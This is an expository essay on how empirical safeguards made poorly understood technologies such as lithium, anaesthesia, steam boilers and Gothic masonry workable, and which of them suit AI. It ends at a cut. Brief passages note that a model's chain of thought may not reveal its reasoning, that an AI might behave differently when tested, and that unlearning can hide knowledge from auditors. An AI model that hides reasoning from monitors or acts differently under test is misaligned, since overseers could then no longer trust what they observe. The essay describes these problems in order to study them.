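# Empirical safeguards that made poorly understood technologies reliable, and which of them carry over to AI

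## Using a technology without knowing its mechanism

An empirical safeguard is a practice that reduces harm from a technology by observing outcomes and limiting exposure, without requiring knowledge of the mechanism. Examples include a mason's rule for the thickness of a wall, a blood test that doctors use to decide when to lower a dose, and a procedure for recalling a faulty product. People have depended on such practices for centuries, because many technologies came into wide use long before anyone could explain them. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent example. The companies that build today's AI systems cannot in general explain why those systems behave as they do, but they release them anyway, relying on tests, staged releases and monitoring. How well each older safeguard suits AI depends on whether its assumptions hold for AI.

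AI developers lack mechanistic understanding, that is, knowledge of which internal parts and processes produce a technology's behaviour, sufficient to predict that behaviour in new conditions. Prediction is the demanding requirement, because people have often had explanations of how a technology worked that accounted for past successes but didn't help them predict new cases.

### Three kinds of knowledge

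People who say they know "how a drug works" may mean any of three things. They may know only that it works, because patients who take it do better than patients who do not. They may know the conditions under which it works, such as the dose, the type of patient and the other medicines that interfere with it. Or they may know why it works, which is mechanistic understanding. Doctors can learn from a clinical trial whether a drug works without learning why, and they cannot determine how much to give from a correct account of the chemistry alone.

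Doctors have used general anaesthesia since William Morton's success with ether in 1846. Researchers first suspected that anaesthetics act on the fats in cell membranes, and later, as *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* recounts, turned to ion channels, the proteins that let charged particles into and out of nerve cells. They now know many of the proteins that the drugs affect, but not which of these effects produce unconsciousness. Specialists often call propofol, a common injected anaesthetic, "GABAergic", meaning that it acts mainly on the receptor for GABA, a chemical that quiets nerve cells. Kale, Goldstein and Pandit (2026), in *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?*, collected laboratory measurements from 310 papers and found little support for the label. Propofol reached half its maximum effect on the GABA receptor at a concentration of 5.44 micromolar, but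 at 3.13 on one type of nicotinic receptor and 4.19 on a channel called HCN1. These differences are small, and most anaesthetics affect several targets at similar concentrations, though a few, such as etomidate, are more selective. Researchers know even less about the brain circuits involved, according to *Recent advances in neural mechanism of general anesthesia induced unconsciousness* (2024).

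Lithium became a treatment for bipolar disorder after the psychiatrist John Cade tried it on about a dozen patients with mania. It helped them, although his reason for trying it was a theory about uric acid that Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, describes as completely false. Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025), in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, review candidate explanations that range from signalling inside cells to the immune system and biological rhythms, and still consider the mechanism not fully understood. One influential theory held that lithium works by depleting inositol, a molecule that cells use in signalling. But Belmaker's laboratory reported in 2020 that ebselen, another compound that lowers inositol in the brain, did not reproduce lithium's effects in key behavioural tests. Belmaker treats efficacy and mechanism as separate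 questions, but acknowledges that without a known mechanism, no laboratory test predicts which patients will respond and chemists have no rational way to design an improved lithium.

High-pressure steam boilers exploded often in the first half of the nineteenth century. According to Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, engineers of the time quickly learned about thermodynamics, the action of steam in the cylinder and the strength of the engine's materials, but had little scientific understanding of how pressure built up in the boiler, what corrosion did to it, or why it burst. In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, a collection that opens with a paper of 1866, Marten sorted 1,046 explosions by cause and left 397 of them unclassified. Marten attributed most of the others to ordinary causes such as corroded plates, wedged safety valves, weak tubes or too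 little water, but admitted that many of these attributions were probably wrong. Some people still believed that steam could break down into an explosive gas inside the boiler. A jury's verdict of 1866 reflected that belief, although the likely cause of the explosion was a manhole that had weakened the shell.

In each of these cases, people were only partly ignorant. A boiler owner who knew no thermodynamics could know that it was dangerous to wedge a safety valve shut, and an early anaesthetist could know that more ether brought deeper sleep. How much harm followed depended on which knowledge was missing. For example, cardiologists once recommended lithium chloride to heart patients as a substitute for table salt, and a wave of fatal poisonings followed. Nobody knew lithium's mechanism then, or later when the Danish psychiatrist Mogens Schou learned the conditions of safe use. He found that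 doctors could give lithium safely if they kept its level in the blood within a range he had worked out by observation.

Leveson argues from history that when a technology gets ahead of its science, accidents increase until science and engineering catch up. Steam fits this rule, since accident rates fell rapidly only after engineers understood how boilers generate steam. Lithium fits it less well, because doctors learned to avoid the mass poisonings even though scientists have not worked out how the drug works in seventy years. The blood test doctors use could perhaps count as engineering catching up. The two histories at least suggest that people can more easily manage without knowing a technology's mechanism when they know the limits of safe use, and that they can sometimes find those limits by measurement alone.

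### In what sense nobody understands current AI

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is an enormous mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Learned numbers called weights determine its behaviour, and a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) has a vast number of them. Engineers write the training program and select the data, but they do not choose the value of any weight or design the resulting model. The program starts with random weights, runs the model on a great deal of text, and repeatedly nudges the weights in whatever direction would have made the model's predictions slightly better. Later rounds of training favour helpful answers and correct solutions in the same incremental way.

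American Scientist's *Escaping AI’s Magic Black Box* (2025) describes trained models as still something of a mystery to engineers, and warns that nobody can repair a technology that nobody understands. The warning is slightly overstated, because developers do change a model's behaviour by training it further, much as doctors treat patients with lithium without fully understanding how it works. However, developers often cannot tell what else the extra training has changed.

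AI developers understand their models poorly even though, unlike anaesthetists, they have complete access to the system's internal workings. Nobody can follow each molecule of propofol through a living brain, but an AI developer can read every weight, record every intermediate number as the model runs, and repeat the run with a single number changed. When a developer releases a model with "open weights", anyone can download the weights and do the same. Developers still cannot derive from these numbers a general account of how the model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried.

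AI developers also know too little about the conditions under which their models work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which followed from a 2023 government summit on AI safety, describes an "evaluation gap" and warns, in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, that results on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, cannot by themselves reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. This may be a more serious problem than not knowing the mechanism. Doctors cannot explain how lithium works, but they know the range of blood levels in which to keep it. AI developers know that their models succeed at a very large number of tasks, but they have a much vaguer idea of where the models begin to fail.

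Developers publish some of what they know in system cards, which report a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. Much of the concern is now about agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps by using software tools. An agent with access to a company's files can delete them, which a chatbot without tools cannot do. Developers also read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer or action. This text is another output of the same poorly understood process, and a model can do part of the work without writing it down, so the chain of thought may not fully explain the model's behaviour. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

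### What interpretability research can explain

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model from the inside. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept, and circuits, which are parts of the network that jointly carry out a recognisable procedure. One of the best-known circuits completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a coin to". Some components detect the name that occurs twice, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name into the output. This is mechanistic understanding in the full sense, but of a very small piece of behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) counts this analysis among the field's successes, but notes that most detailed analyses of circuits concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests.

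Agents are harder to explain because their input changes every time they open a page or run a command. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that the field's successful explanations mostly come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that, in general, an analysis may find one causal pathway behind a behaviour and miss the rest, and that the effort required grows quickly with the size of the model and the complexity of what it does. It adds that correctly identifying a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour, and that an intervention that works on one model may fail on another.

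Newer tools can reveal things that a model's outputs do not, even without fully explaining how the model works. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present preliminary work on an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied single neurons, the smallest computing units in the network. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the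 knowledge rather than remove it, so a tester who looked only at the model's answers could easily have concluded that it was gone.

Researchers disagree about how much further this can go. In December 2025 Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems of more direct practical use. A year later Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, away from a long-term programme to understand a network's mechanisms fully. Anthropic made the shift partly because it urgently needed interpretability for present-day safety work, including investigations of models that had attacked real computer systems.

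Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is far more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which would make single neurons nearly useless for understanding a network. Cammarata attributes their conclusion to ordinary, mostly fixable faults in the early models they studied. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one such image model were easy to interpret, but after routine improvements to the design, 99 to 100 per cent were. Cammarata now believes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights.

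Even if the hypothesis is right, knowing what each neuron responds to would not be enough to predict what all of them together will do with a new input. Anaesthesia research has a similar gap, since researchers have identified many molecular targets but have no agreed account of how they add up to unconsciousness. Cammarata's result would make the remaining work easier to begin, because researchers could study the network directly without first untangling it, but it would not give developers the understanding they lack when they release a model today.

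### Reliability and safety

Until they have that understanding, developers have to judge their safeguards by results, and it is easy to confuse reliability with safety. A technology is reliable if it rarely fails in stated conditions, and safe if failure does little harm. *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson's book on accident prevention, gives the example of a chemical plant that manufactures its product very reliably while releasing toxic material into its surroundings. The plant can meet all its production targets and still be unsafe, because the targets don't cover harm to its neighbours. Making a technology more reliable can even make it less safe. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but the pressure is higher when it does burst, so the damage may be worse.

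The phrase "stated conditions" is hard to apply to AI because people use general-purpose models for purposes their developers never listed. A low error rate on a test shows reliability only on that test. Safety also depends on what an error leads to. A mistake that wastes a minute of a chatbot user's time may do irreversible damage when made by an agent with access to a hospital's records.

Marten's records include a case that is the reverse of the chemical plant. The haystack boiler, a large, weak vessel common in Staffordshire, had perhaps exploded more often than any other type. Yet most of its explosions went unrecorded, because these boilers generally stood in isolated spots at collieries and seldom did enough damage or killed enough people to attract attention.

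## When trial and error is a safe way to learn

To learn safely by trial and error, people need to notice their errors, and the errors need to be small enough to bear. Haystack boilers did little harm when they burst, but hardly anyone recorded the explosions, so other owners could learn little from them. Much of what engineers, doctors and regulators do with poorly understood technologies is an attempt to keep errors small and make sure people notice them.

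### The case for permitting errors

Days after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote *Trial Without Error* (1979), which attacked the demand that a new technology be guaranteed against error before anyone tries it. He remarked that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models, he argued, are rarely reliable. People find the faults through use, so early users suffer from them and later users benefit from the corrections. If a rule forbids the early trials, nobody finds or corrects the faults, and the technology stays as dangerous as it was at the start.

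The history of steam boilers only partly supports Wildavsky. Boilers became much safer, but only after decades of fatal explosions, and Leveson credits better science more than the accumulation of accidents. Wildavsky could reply that few people would have bothered with the science without working engines.

He also thought that because people can imagine far more harms than have happened, a society that tries to prevent them all has fewer resources left for coping with one that nobody foresaw. He called the first approach, prevention, anticipation and the second, coping, resilience, and he wanted a balance between them. He thought resilience depended on variety, so he accepted nuclear power as one source of energy among several, but would have wanted to limit it if it had been about to dominate the industry.

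Wildavsky allowed an exception to learning by trial and error. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) held that where the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people must anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* favours resilience in most cases but also grants that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. The practical dispute is therefore about how many technologies fall under the exception. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) uses his argument against rules that try to settle every hypothetical worst case in advance. That objection is fair, but it does not settle whether a particular worst case would be unrecoverable.

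### What defeats trial and error

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how the United States had regulated toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, to find out when trial and error stops being safe. They identify four conditions that make it fail. A trial may expose a very large area, even the whole globe, so that one error harms enormous numbers of people. The harm may be irreversible. It may accumulate for years before anyone suspects it. And there may be too many possible hazards to monitor. American industry was using more than sixty thousand chemicals, and nobody had the information to decide which to examine first.

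They began their research expecting to find that regulators had botched the job, and were surprised by how sensible the regulators' methods were. Even with pesticides, where harms often took decades to surface, the delay had slowed learning but not prevented it. They allow that luck, and harms still to emerge, may explain part of the good record. They credit the rest to five strategies:

1. Protect against the worst outcome, for example by containing it or by banning the riskiest uses.
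2. Err on the side of caution in deciding how strong the protection should be.
3. Test the danger deliberately instead of waiting for accidents.
4. Set priorities, since nobody can study every hazard at once.
5. Learn from experience, and tighten or relax the protections accordingly.

Research on recombinant DNA, in which biologists splice genes from one organism into another, came closest to using all five. In the mid-1970s some scientists feared that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the research, banned six classes of experiment. It required sealed laboratories with air locks for the most hazardous of the remaining experiments, and host bacteria too weak to survive outside.

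With those protections in place, researchers tested whether the work was dangerous. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion bacteria of the standard laboratory strain, and all the bacteria died within a few days. Investigators also tried to make something harmful by putting the DNA of a virus into the bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. One of thirteen combinations caused illness, at a much lower rate than the virus alone would have, though critics pointed out that even this was a new route of infection. The NIH loosened its rules in 1978 and again in 1981, and by the spring of 1982 it no longer prohibited any class of experiment.

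Nuclear regulators could not do the same, because they could not guarantee to contain an accident in a large reactor, and a deliberate meltdown would have shown them only one of the many courses a meltdown can take. Their risk estimates therefore remained hypothetical and disputed. Some critics thought the debate over recombinant DNA had calmed down because biologists united once outsiders threatened to regulate them. Morone and Woodhouse think self-interest played some part but cannot explain the difference between the two fields, because nuclear experts kept disagreeing in public even though the Atomic Energy Commission, too, both funded and regulated their field.

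They conclude that trial and error works well as long as errors are bearable and people get intelligible feedback fairly soon. Where a technology does not meet these conditions, they advise decision makers to create them. If an error could be severe, they advise containing it before experimenting. If feedback will be slow, they advise trying several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did because it could not wait to see whether one method of enriching uranium would work.

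### Acting early or acting late

Such conditions are easiest to create while a technology is young, which is also when people know least about it. The British scholar David Collingridge set out this problem in 1980, and Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, show how much recent writing on responsible innovation starts from it. Early on, people can change a technology easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, repeats Collingridge's example of the car. Its design was easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol, and is hard to change now that everybody knows about them.

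Collingridge had little faith in better prediction, so he advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply, which usually means small units, short lead times and low fixed costs. Croy objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. A carmaker in 1908, for example, could not have budgeted for monitoring air pollution. This is a good objection, but it does not refute the advice, and even Croy thinks that people can usually predict to some degree and should always keep some easily corrected options among those they develop.

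Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is more hopeful than Collingridge, who assumed that knowledge rises as control falls. Parson treats the two as varying separately, and finds that regulators have managed many risks well because strength in one made up for weakness in the other. A new kind of factory may emit pollutants that chemists already understand, so its dangers are familiar. In nuclear power and aviation, serious failures are rare and hard to analyse, but competent organisations run the equipment and can build in many layers of protection. Knowledge was even weaker in the recombinant DNA case, but scientists depended on public funding, so the authorities could stop the work. Parson admits that this last success might have been luck.

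Parson expects more trouble when people discover that something already in wide use causes harm in a previously unknown way, as with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and when the harm depends mainly on how people respond to a technology. He places artificial intelligence in a further group of diffuse, weakly defined technologies, along with nanotechnology, synthetic biology and others. Each name covers many different activities, and the risks depend on what people choose to do with them. The risks are therefore poorly understood. They are also hard to control, because a rule that targets a technology by name will restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

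That judgement predates today's chatbots and agents. A frontier model is more clearly defined than "artificial intelligence" was in 2016, and only a few companies can train one, so controlling training may now be more like controlling reactors. But the uses of these models are as diffuse as Parson feared, and developers can't control copies of models with open weights.

### Eight conditions

The arguments above and the histories of particular technologies suggest eight conditions. The more of them a technology meets, the safer it is to learn about it by using it. The examples below come from Morone and Woodhouse, except for the calculation under independence, which is a made-up illustration of their point that safety systems may share a common fault.

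1. A **bounded trial** is one whose worst outcome is small enough to survive and learn from. When beekeepers in the late nineteenth century complained that orchard sprays were killing their bees, entomologists put netting around a tree and its bees and sprayed it as usual. A large share of the bees died, and by the 1890s experts were advising farmers to spray only after the blossom had finished.
2. An **early warning** is an observable sign that reliably comes before serious failure and leaves time to act. Before the Three Mile Island accident, a similar problem had already occurred at the Davis-Besse reactor. The regulator received the information but apparently lost sight of it among masses of other reports.
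3. A **short feedback delay** means that little time passes between a harm beginning and someone recognising it and its cause. DDT failed badly here, since persuasive evidence against it took some twenty-five years to accumulate.
4. **Continuity** is the property that a small change in dose, size or design produces a small change in behaviour. Designers of early reactors relied on a building that could contain the worst credible accident. As reactors grew, they passed the size at which anyone could guarantee that the building would hold, and a good record with small reactors no longer showed that people could survive an accident in a large one.
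5. **Stability** is the property that the thing in use remains the thing that was tested. American utilities had their reactors partly custom-built to suit each site, so what operators learned from one often did not apply to the next.
6. **Indifference to testing** is the property that a system behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing or watching it. Chemicals have this property, but the people who test them may not. After discovering flawed and even fraudulent toxicology tests, US agencies began routine audits of the laboratories.
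7. **Independence** is the property that one unit's failure does not make the others fail at the same time. Suppose a reactor has two safety systems, each of which fails once in a thousand demands. If they are independent, both fail together once in a million. If a common fault lies behind every failure, both fail together once in a thousand.
8. **Reversibility** is the property that people can withdraw a technology and stop or undo most of its harm. Polluted groundwater lacks it, because an aquifer can take centuries to recover.

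Bounded trials, short feedback delay and reversibility come directly from Morone and Woodhouse, and Collingridge's preference for easily corrected decisions largely overlaps with them. Early warning and independence extend this work. Morone and Woodhouse discuss missed warnings and shared faults but make neither a general condition, and Wildavsky's faith in variety makes sense only if the energy sources do not all fail together.

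The remaining three conditions are inferences from cases such as lithium. Schou's range of safe blood levels is useful because a slightly higher level has a slightly stronger effect, because lithium is the same substance every year, and because it acts the same way whether or not a doctor is measuring it. Writers on chemicals and reactors had little reason to state the last condition, since chemicals don't act differently when observed.

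*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and sets sixteen conditions for doing it responsibly. Several match the conditions above, including containment, monitoring, the ability to stop, and reversibility of harm. Many of the others concern consent and fairness, which matter however well people are learning. Van de Poel also calls for deliberate, gradual scaling up, which limits harm only if the technology has continuity. Nothing on the list corresponds to stability or indifference to testing.

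### When use grows faster than knowledge

A delay in recognising a harm does more damage the faster a technology spreads. If use doubles every T months and people take D months to recognise a harm, use grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) in that time. With a six-month delay, the factor is about 1.4 if use doubles yearly and 64 if it doubles monthly. In the yearly case, about 29 per cent of the use at the time of discovery was added after the harm began. In the monthly case, 98 per cent was.

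The factor depends only on the ratio of D to T, so people can reduce it either by slowing the spread or by noticing the harm sooner. With monthly doubling, cutting the delay from six months to one reduces the factor from 64 to 2. The calculation measures exposure, not injury, and no technology can keep doubling every month for long.

But recognising a harm does not stop it. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI in robots and other machines, stresses that public institutions need time to observe events and more time to interpret and respond to them. If a response takes another six months, the monthly case grows by a factor of 4,096 in that time.

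*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study the other remedy, slowing the spread, for a technology that nobody can undo. People in the model learn about the technology's dangers both by developing it further, which is risky, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. Holding back now preserves the option of stopping later if the technology proves too dangerous. The resulting policy is a speed limit that adapts over time, which a regulator can set without knowing the firm's preferences or how the firm learns. The argument assumes the technology is irreversible, so it is weaker for a product that its maker can withdraw.

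## Geometric rules in medieval masonry

Cathedral builders learned slowly, by trial and error. A cathedral could take centuries to finish, and a master mason could study the work of earlier generations before starting his own. Engineers began to apply a theory of forces to buildings only in the nineteenth century, so he relied on geometric rules. Many of the buildings still stand, but judging the rules by these survivors somewhat overstates how reliable they were, because it leaves out the buildings that fell early.

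### From the span to the buttress

A stone arch or vault (a curved stone ceiling) pushes outwards at its feet as well as downwards. Medieval builders resisted this push, called the thrust, with buttresses, which are heavy masses of masonry set against the outside of the wall. Their main structural decisions were therefore how thick to make the arch and how deep to make the buttress.

In *Why ancient cathedrals stand up*, the engineer Jacques Heyman explains that builders found the right shapes by trial and error and condensed them into numerical rules, some of which survive in the biblical book of Ezekiel. Huerta (2006), in *Galileo was Wrong*, reports a set of late Gothic rules based on the span of the choir, the part of the church around the altar. The builder made the wall's thickness one tenth of the span and the buttress's depth three tenths. He then used the wall's thickness to size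 the ribs of the vault and the stone bars of the windows.

Another rule set the depth of a buttress without arithmetic. The mason divided the curve of the arch into three equal parts, drew a straight line from one of the dividing points to the nearer foot of the arch, and extended it outwards by the same distance. The end of the line marked the outer face of the buttress. For a semicircular arch, this depth is a quarter of the span, or 3 m for a span of 12 m. A pointed arch pushes outwards less, and the same drawing gives it a slightly shallower buttress. A mason who followed the rule therefore made some allowance for the thrust without being able to measure it.

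Rodrigo Gil de Hontañón, a sixteenth-century Spanish master, left seven formulas for the depth of a buttress. According to *The Mechanization of Design in the 16th Century*, they do not seem to come from theoretical analysis. Gil admitted that he had looked for the reason behind such rules and asked other Spanish and foreign architects, but none could give it. In some of his results, unusually, the buttresses become more slender relative to the span as the building grows. Huerta, in *Geometry and equilibrium*, interprets this as a finer adjustment for the thin vaults of Gil's time, and considers the simpler proportional rules correct in most cases.

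### Why the rules worked

Half an arch falls over on its own, but it will stand if something pushes horizontally against its top with the right force. In a complete arch, the other half supplies that push. The horizontal force is the same at every joint, while the weight of the stones above increases towards the foot, so the combined force becomes steeper. The line of thrust is the curve joining the points where this force crosses each joint.

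In 1675 the English scientist Robert Hooke pictured the line that forces follow through an arch as a hanging chain turned upside down. A hanging chain can only pull, and it settles into the shape in which the pulls balance its weight. If someone could freeze that shape and invert it, every pull would become a push, and the resulting arch would carry its own weight entirely by compression. Few real arches have exactly this shape, but the mathematician David Gregory added that an arch of another shape stands because an inverted chain fits somewhere within its thickness.

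Heyman turned this insight into a modern theory in 1966. He made three assumptions about masonry:

1. Stone is infinitely strong in compression, so it never crushes.
2. Masonry has no strength in tension, so its joints open freely when something pulls them apart.
3. The stones do not slide over one another.

None of these assumptions is exactly true, but all are reasonable for most old buildings, which have weak mortar, rough stone and low stresses. If they hold, an arch can fail only by folding. Where the line of thrust reaches one edge of the stonework, the joint opens at the other edge and the stones can turn as if on a hinge. An arch with three hinges is still stable. In Heyman's example, the banks under a bridge yield a little when the builders remove the wooden supports, and the arch spreads and cracks in three places but still stands. A fourth hinge can turn the arch into a mechanism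 that collapses.

The safe theorem follows from the same theory. If anyone can find a line of thrust that balances the loads and lies wholly inside the masonry, the structure cannot collapse under those loads. The line does not have to be the one the forces actually follow. This matters because nobody can know the actual line, which shifts whenever the ground settles or the wind blows.

No line of thrust fits inside a semicircular arch thinner than about one eighteenth of its span. The limit for a 12 m span is about 67 cm, and an arch twice that thick has plenty of room for the line. Whether the line fits depends only on the arch's shape. If a builder doubles every dimension of an arch that carries its own weight, all the weights grow by the same factor, so the line of thrust keeps its form and still fits. A rule stated as a fraction of the span therefore works as well for a large church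 as for a small one.

This reasoning requires the stress in the stone to be far below the level that would crush it, as it usually is in cathedrals. Heyman estimates that the stress is less than a tenth of that level in the piers under a central tower, about a hundredth in flying buttresses and vaults, and a thousandth in infill panels. In theory, a column of ordinary sandstone could rise 2 km before its own weight crushed its base, whereas the tallest vault in any Gothic cathedral, at Beauvais in northern France, is 48 m high.

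### Galileo's objection

Galileo argued in 1638 that proportional design could not be right. If a builder doubles every dimension of a structure, its weight grows eightfold but the cross-section of each part only fourfold, so the stress in the material doubles. Large structures must therefore be thicker in proportion than small ones, just as large animals need thicker bones. He applied this argument to palaces and temples, and many later historians concluded that the cathedral builders had succeeded despite their rules.

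Huerta accepts Galileo's arithmetic but replies that it concerns strength, whereas masonry fails through lack of stability. In his example, a sandstone arch spanning 18 m has a limit thickness of about 1 m. Adding only 8 cm would keep the stress down to a fifth of what would crush the stone, but the arch would still be on the verge of collapse. Stability requires roughly twice the limit thickness. Real buildings are consistent with Huerta's argument. The domes of San Biagio in Montepulciano and St Peter's in Rome have very similar proportions, although the first spans 14 m and the second 42 m.

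Galileo's law does win in the end, if the building is large enough. For an arch of twice the limit thickness, Huerta calculates the span at which strength takes over as

s = (2/π) × (σ/γ),

where σ is the highest stress the builder will allow and γ is the weight of the masonry per unit of volume. With the same sandstone and the same allowance as before, s is about 128 m. The longest medieval span, a bridge at Trezzo in Italy, measured 72 m. Medieval builders were thus on the safe side of a limit that they had no means of calculating.

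Huerta also shows how the wrong theory could do damage. The nave columns of the cathedral of Palma de Mallorca look too slender to resist the sideways push of the aisle vaults. The builder piled pyramids and walls of stone on top of the high vaults so that their weight turns the thrust downwards through the columns. A restorer who thought only about stress might remove that weight to relieve the columns, and could bring the structure down.

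### The two collapses at Beauvais

The builders of Beauvais finished the choir in 1272, and part of its vaulting fell in 1284. *Beauvais Cathedral* (Rodríguez Elizalde, 2025) reviews explanations by about ten scholars and finds no consensus. The nineteenth-century architect Viollet-le-Duc thought that small stone shafts in the upper supports had broken and destabilised the structure above. Others have blamed spans that were too wide for such thin piers. Wolfe and Mark tested a scale model in 1976 and concluded that changing winds had cracked a pier. Como proposed in 2009 that the mortar deformed slowly under load until the piers buckled.

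Heyman's analysis found the structure sound, and he suspected that the soil had settled, which can take about twelve years under a new load. Vernhes, Renault and Zotna reject this in *Cathédrale de Beauvais*, because the soil there drains too easily to settle so slowly and the medieval repairers added masonry above without strengthening the foundations. They think the cause was a decision during construction to raise the vaults by several metres, although the parts below had been sized for a lower building. In their account, small, permanent movements then loosened the stones of the ribs over several years.

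The success of the repairs is only weak evidence for this account. The repairers added piers between the existing ones, which shortened the spans, stiffened the upper parts and reduced the load on each pier, so several of the theories explain that success equally well. The cause of the collapse remains disputed. If Vernhes and colleagues are right, the builders departed from proven proportions, and the collapse counts in favour of the rules. If wind or slow deformation caused it, the builders faced dangers that a rule about spans and thicknesses did not cover.

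The second collapse is easier to explain. In 1569 the builders began a tower about 150 m high over the crossing, where the arms of the church meet. Together with its piers it weighed some 10,000 tonnes. The nave was still unbuilt, so nothing supported the crossing on its western side. Vernhes and colleagues attribute the collapse to the excessive load and the missing support, and say the foundations may have hastened it. Written accounts from the months and years before the collapse describe a slow, visible failure. There was time to act on this warning, but the tower fell on Ascension Day in 1573.

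### How masters argued at Milan

When the rules conflicted, masters had no calculation that could settle the matter. The records of Milan cathedral, begun in 1386, show that its administrators called in experts from Italy, France and Germany and put disputed questions to panels (Ceriani Sebregondi and Schofield, 2016, *First Principles*). In 1391 the geometer Gabriele Stornaloco used equilateral triangles to set the heights of the church, with the top of the nave vault at 84 braccia, or about 50 m. The following year a meeting of 14 engineers and 35 administrators lowered the top of the vault to 76 braccia.

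In January 1400 the French master Jean Mignot raised 54 objections to the work on Milan Cathedral. Ceriani Sebregondi (2019), in *“Ars sine scientia” or rather “Ars sine geometria”?*, counts 21 about the structure. Mignot predicted that the church would certainly fall, and demanded piers three times as thick. The local Lombard masters replied that their marble was stronger than Parisian stone, that pointed arches push outwards less than round ones, and that what stands vertically cannot fall. They also cited Aristotle, very inaccurately, and left 29 objections unanswered.

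Mignot's best-known remark was *ars sine scientia nihil est*, which the historian James Ackerman read as a defence of theory against mere practice. Ceriani Sebregondi shows that *scientia* in these minutes consistently refers to geometry, and that the Lombards answered that geometry is nothing without practice. On this reading, both sides belonged to the same craft. Mignot wanted to return to Stornaloco's original figure, while the Lombards defended their practical adjustments to it, and neither side could calculate the force in a pier.

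The cathedral never fell, but Mignot had identified its weakest point, so its later history did not fully vindicate either side. Coronelli, Caggioni and Zanella, in *Cathedral of Milan*, find that the four crossing piers carry about 3,000 tonnes each, twice the load of the other piers, with only a third more cross-section. Around 1470, new arches above them pushed their tops outwards by about 10 cm and broke the iron ties between them, and the builders stopped work. The piers first showed cracks in the nineteenth century, when builders added small towers above them, and they needed major repairs in the twentieth.

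Part of the trouble came from a difference in stiffness that the builders did not know about. They faced the piers with marble and filled them partly with another stone that was similar in strength but less than a fifth as stiff. As the poorly connected core settled, the outer ring took too much of the load.

### What the craft depended on

A medieval master had worked as an apprentice and then a journeyman before he designed anything, and much of what he learned was never written in the manuals. He needed that experience to apply the rules. For example, a cracked arch may be stable, so he had to judge which cracks mattered. He also worked with much the same materials as his teachers, so their experience still applied to his buildings. The marble and its filling at Milan show how a difference that seemed harmless could make that experience unreliable.

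Slow construction also helped. At Beauvais the ground sank by several centimetres during the work, but the builders kept checking the geometry and could correct for the movement. The builders at Milan had time to stop, argue and consult before adding the dome. Neither the checks nor the consultation protected against a fault that took twelve years to appear.

The masons' rules worked because stone had so much unused strength that shape alone decided whether a building stood, though none of the masons knew this. Better theory did not always help people who had the wrong facts. In the 1760s two scholars calculated that the crossing of Milan Cathedral could safely carry a large spire. The spire still stands, but round arches hidden behind the walls, which the scholars did not know about, bear its load. Coronelli and colleagues find that the structure the scholars had in mind would not have been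 safe.

AI developers also rely on rules they found by experience, including the scaling laws they use to predict how larger models will perform. Such a rule can be right for a reason nobody knows, and may hold far beyond the cases that suggested it, as the masons' rules did. But people can't tell from the rule where it will stop holding. A mason could not have learned from any number of sound 20 m vaults that strength would begin to matter at 128 m, and a developer cannot tell from a run of well-behaved models how much further the same methods will work. The masons turned out to have an enormous margin, but nobody has shown that AI developers have one.

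## Safety factors and design codes

Medieval masons' buildings had a large reserve of strength, though the masons didn't know it. By the mid-nineteenth century, engineers were choosing this reserve deliberately and expressing it as a safety factor, which is a structure's capacity divided by the load its designer expects. If a beam can carry 300 tonnes and the designer expects 150, the factor is 2. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, traces the term to an 1858 textbook and notes that the German railway engineer Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s.

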